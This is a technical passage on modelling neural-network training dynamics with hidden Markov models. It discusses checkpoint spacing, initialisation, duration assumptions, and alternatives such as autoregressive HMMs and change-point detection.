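Another option for a positive metric, such as a norm, is $\ln\big(f(w_t)/f(w_0)\big)$, the logarithm of its value relative to the start of the run. This keeps the size of the change and uses no later checkpoints, so it would also work during a run. It wouldn't suit the average weight or the trace, which can be zero or negative. The metrics would still be on different scales, so the researcher would have to divide each by a constant estimated from earlier runs.

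### Checkpoint spacing

The HMM's unit of time is the checkpoint, so a period with many checkpoints has more influence on the states and on the mean and standard deviation used for scaling. In the PolyPythias, only 13 of the 154 checkpoints come from the first 2,000 steps, which contain all of Fehlauer and colleagues' phase boundaries.

If 154 checkpoints of such a run were instead evenly spaced on a log scale between step 1 and step 143,000, half of them would come before about step 380, in the first 0.3% of training. An HMM fitted to them would give that period half its weight and might well put most of its boundaries there. Both schedules are valid, but maps made with different schedules shouldn't be compared state by state.

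Uneven spacing is also inconsistent with the transition matrix. The PolyPythias' first few checkpoints are one or two steps apart and the later ones are 1,000 steps apart, but the HMM uses the same probability of leaving a state for both. A continuous-time HMM avoids this by making the transition probabilities depend on the gap $\Delta$ between checkpoints:

$$A(\Delta) = e^{Q\Delta}$$

where $Q$ is a matrix of transition rates. For a state that a run can't re-enter, a 97% chance of staying over 1,000 steps then becomes a 99.997% chance over one step. This would correct the transitions, though the later checkpoints would still dominate the estimates of the means and covariances.

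The length of the record matters for similar reasons. If a run continues long after its metrics have settled, the extra checkpoints shift the scaled values and make the final state look more important. Visualization Training's *HMM Module*, the documentation for Hu and colleagues' software, describes an optional limit on how many rows of data the fitting function uses. The worked example sets this limit to 100 but never passes it to the function, so a researcher who copied the example could wrongly think that the fit ignored the end of each run.

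Runs of different lengths also have unequal influence. hmmlearn takes several runs as one long table and a list of their lengths. If the user omits the list, it treats the table as a single run and the jump from the end of one seed to the start of the next as a transition. The map would then have an arrow from the last state back to the first, which looks the same as a run in which the network lost what it had learned.

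### Why one starting guess isn't enough

Baum–Welch can stop at a poor local maximum. Suppose that a metric stays near 0, then near 1, then near 10, with little noise, and that we fit three states. If the initial means are 0.5, 9.9 and 10.1, the first state covers both lower levels and the other two divide the top level between them. A small change to any of the means makes the fit worse, so neither upper state moves down to cover one of the lower levels.

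The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. Guan did this for every number of states and again for the final fit. If a single start has a 10% chance of finding the best solution, five starts have a 41% chance and 30 have 96%. The neuroscience study *Two dissociable axes of brain hierarchical dynamics track universal and population-specific effects* used five starts to choose the number of states and 30 for the final fit, so by this calculation its final fit is more reliable than its choice of state number.

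Hu and colleagues don't report how many starts they used. The example for their software limits Baum–Welch to ten iterations, which may be too few for it to converge. A simple check is to plot the likelihood on the fitted runs against the number of states. A six-state model can fit those runs at least as well as a five-state model, so if the likelihood falls as states are added, the search has missed a better solution.

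### How long a state lasts

An HMM also makes an assumption about durations. If the chance of staying in a state is $a$ at each checkpoint, the probability that a visit lasts exactly $m$ checkpoints is

$$P(m) = a^{m-1}(1-a)$$

which is a geometric distribution. Its mean is $1/(1-a)$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{a}/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.97$, the mean is about 33 checkpoints and the standard deviation is almost as large. About a quarter of visits should last ten checkpoints or fewer, and about 5% should last more than 100. The single most likely duration is one checkpoint, whatever the value of $a$.

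Training runs don't behave like this. The 14M PolyPythias, for example, have nearly constant state durations. The false assumption probably has little effect on the boundaries when the states are far apart. In the straight-line example, all 11 transitions between the 12 states lower the log-likelihood by only about 60 units, while the narrower blocks raise it by almost 2,500. The assumption affects the labels more where two emission distributions overlap.

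The assumption of geometric durations matters much more for forecasting. Hu and colleagues say that their HMM is generally predictive of the next set of metrics, which is plausible for states that last many checkpoints, since predicting no change is usually right. But under this assumption, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the run has been there. If a run has already spent 60 checkpoints in a state where other seeds spent 30, the HMM gives it the same chance of leaving at the next checkpoint as a run that has just arrived. The HMM therefore can't be used to detect an overdue transition, which might be a useful sign of trouble.

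### Models with other assumptions

A hidden semi-Markov model gives every state its own distribution of durations, $p_k(m)$. The forward algorithm then has to consider how long the current visit has lasted:

$$\alpha_t(k) = \sum_{m}\sum_{j \neq k} \alpha_{t-m}(j)\, a_{jk}\, p_k(m) \prod_{u=t-m+1}^{t} b_k(z_u)$$

Here $\alpha_t(k)$ is the joint probability of the observations up to time $t$ and a visit to state $k$ that ends at $t$. This model could learn that a state normally lasts 30 to 36 checkpoints and assign a low probability to a visit of 60. It wouldn't prevent false stages, because a straight line divided into equal blocks has very regular durations, which would fit this model even better than they fit an ordinary HMM.

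An autoregressive HMM deals with drift directly. Each state describes how the metrics change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$z_t = B_k z_{t-1} + c_k + \varepsilon_t$$

where $B_k$ is a matrix, $c_k$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. With one metric, $B_k = 1$ and a constant $c_k$ describe the whole straight line, so one state is enough. A new state would mean that the metrics had started to move in a different way. Hu and colleagues suggest this model for future work and cite Batty and colleagues (2019), who used it to divide videos of behaviour into meaningful segments.

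With 14 metrics and full matrices, each state of the autoregressive HMM needs 315 emission parameters instead of 119, so a five-state model has 1,599 parameters in total. Letting each metric depend only on its own previous value would reduce the 315 to 133. The model would also have to allow for unequal gaps between checkpoints, since a metric normally changes more over 1,000 steps than over one. If the learning rate falls gradually, the metrics may slow down gradually too. The autoregressive HMM could then divide that slowdown into several states, much as the ordinary HMM divides the line.

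In the neuroscience study, the states all have the same mean and differ only in their covariances, so they capture how the signal fluctuates and not its average level. Such states might help separate calm from unstable periods of training, but only if the trend is removed first. On a straight line centred on zero, the values are far from zero at both ends and close to it in the middle, so the HMM would assign the start and end of a steady run to a "volatile" state.

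Change-point detection doesn't use recurring states at all. It looks for the times at which a run's behaviour changes, and it can find the best set of them exactly. If $C(s+1, t)$ measures how badly one segment fits the checkpoints from $s+1$ to $t$, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each segment, the lowest total cost up to time $t$ is

$$F(t) = \min_{s < t}\big[F(s) + C(s+1, t) + \beta\big], \qquad F(0) = 0$$

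For 1,000 checkpoints, a computer can easily score all of the roughly 500,000 possible segments, and the method needs no random starts. The result still depends on the shape allowed within each segment. Fitting segments with a constant mean would split the straight line at least as readily as an HMM does, while fitting segments with a slope would keep it as one segment.

Guan proposes change-point detection and a constrained form of k-means as alternatives for drifting data. The standard detectors in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* missed most of the declines in actual training runs, but raising an alarm about one run is harder than dividing up finished runs.

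Change points could be used to check a training map, but they can't replace one, because a change in one seed has no label that connects it to a change in another. A researcher could fit sloped segments to each PolyPythias run separately and compare the changes in slope with the HMM's boundaries. If a boundary falls in the middle of a long straight segment in most seeds, the HMM probably put it there only because it had to divide a steady drift into states.
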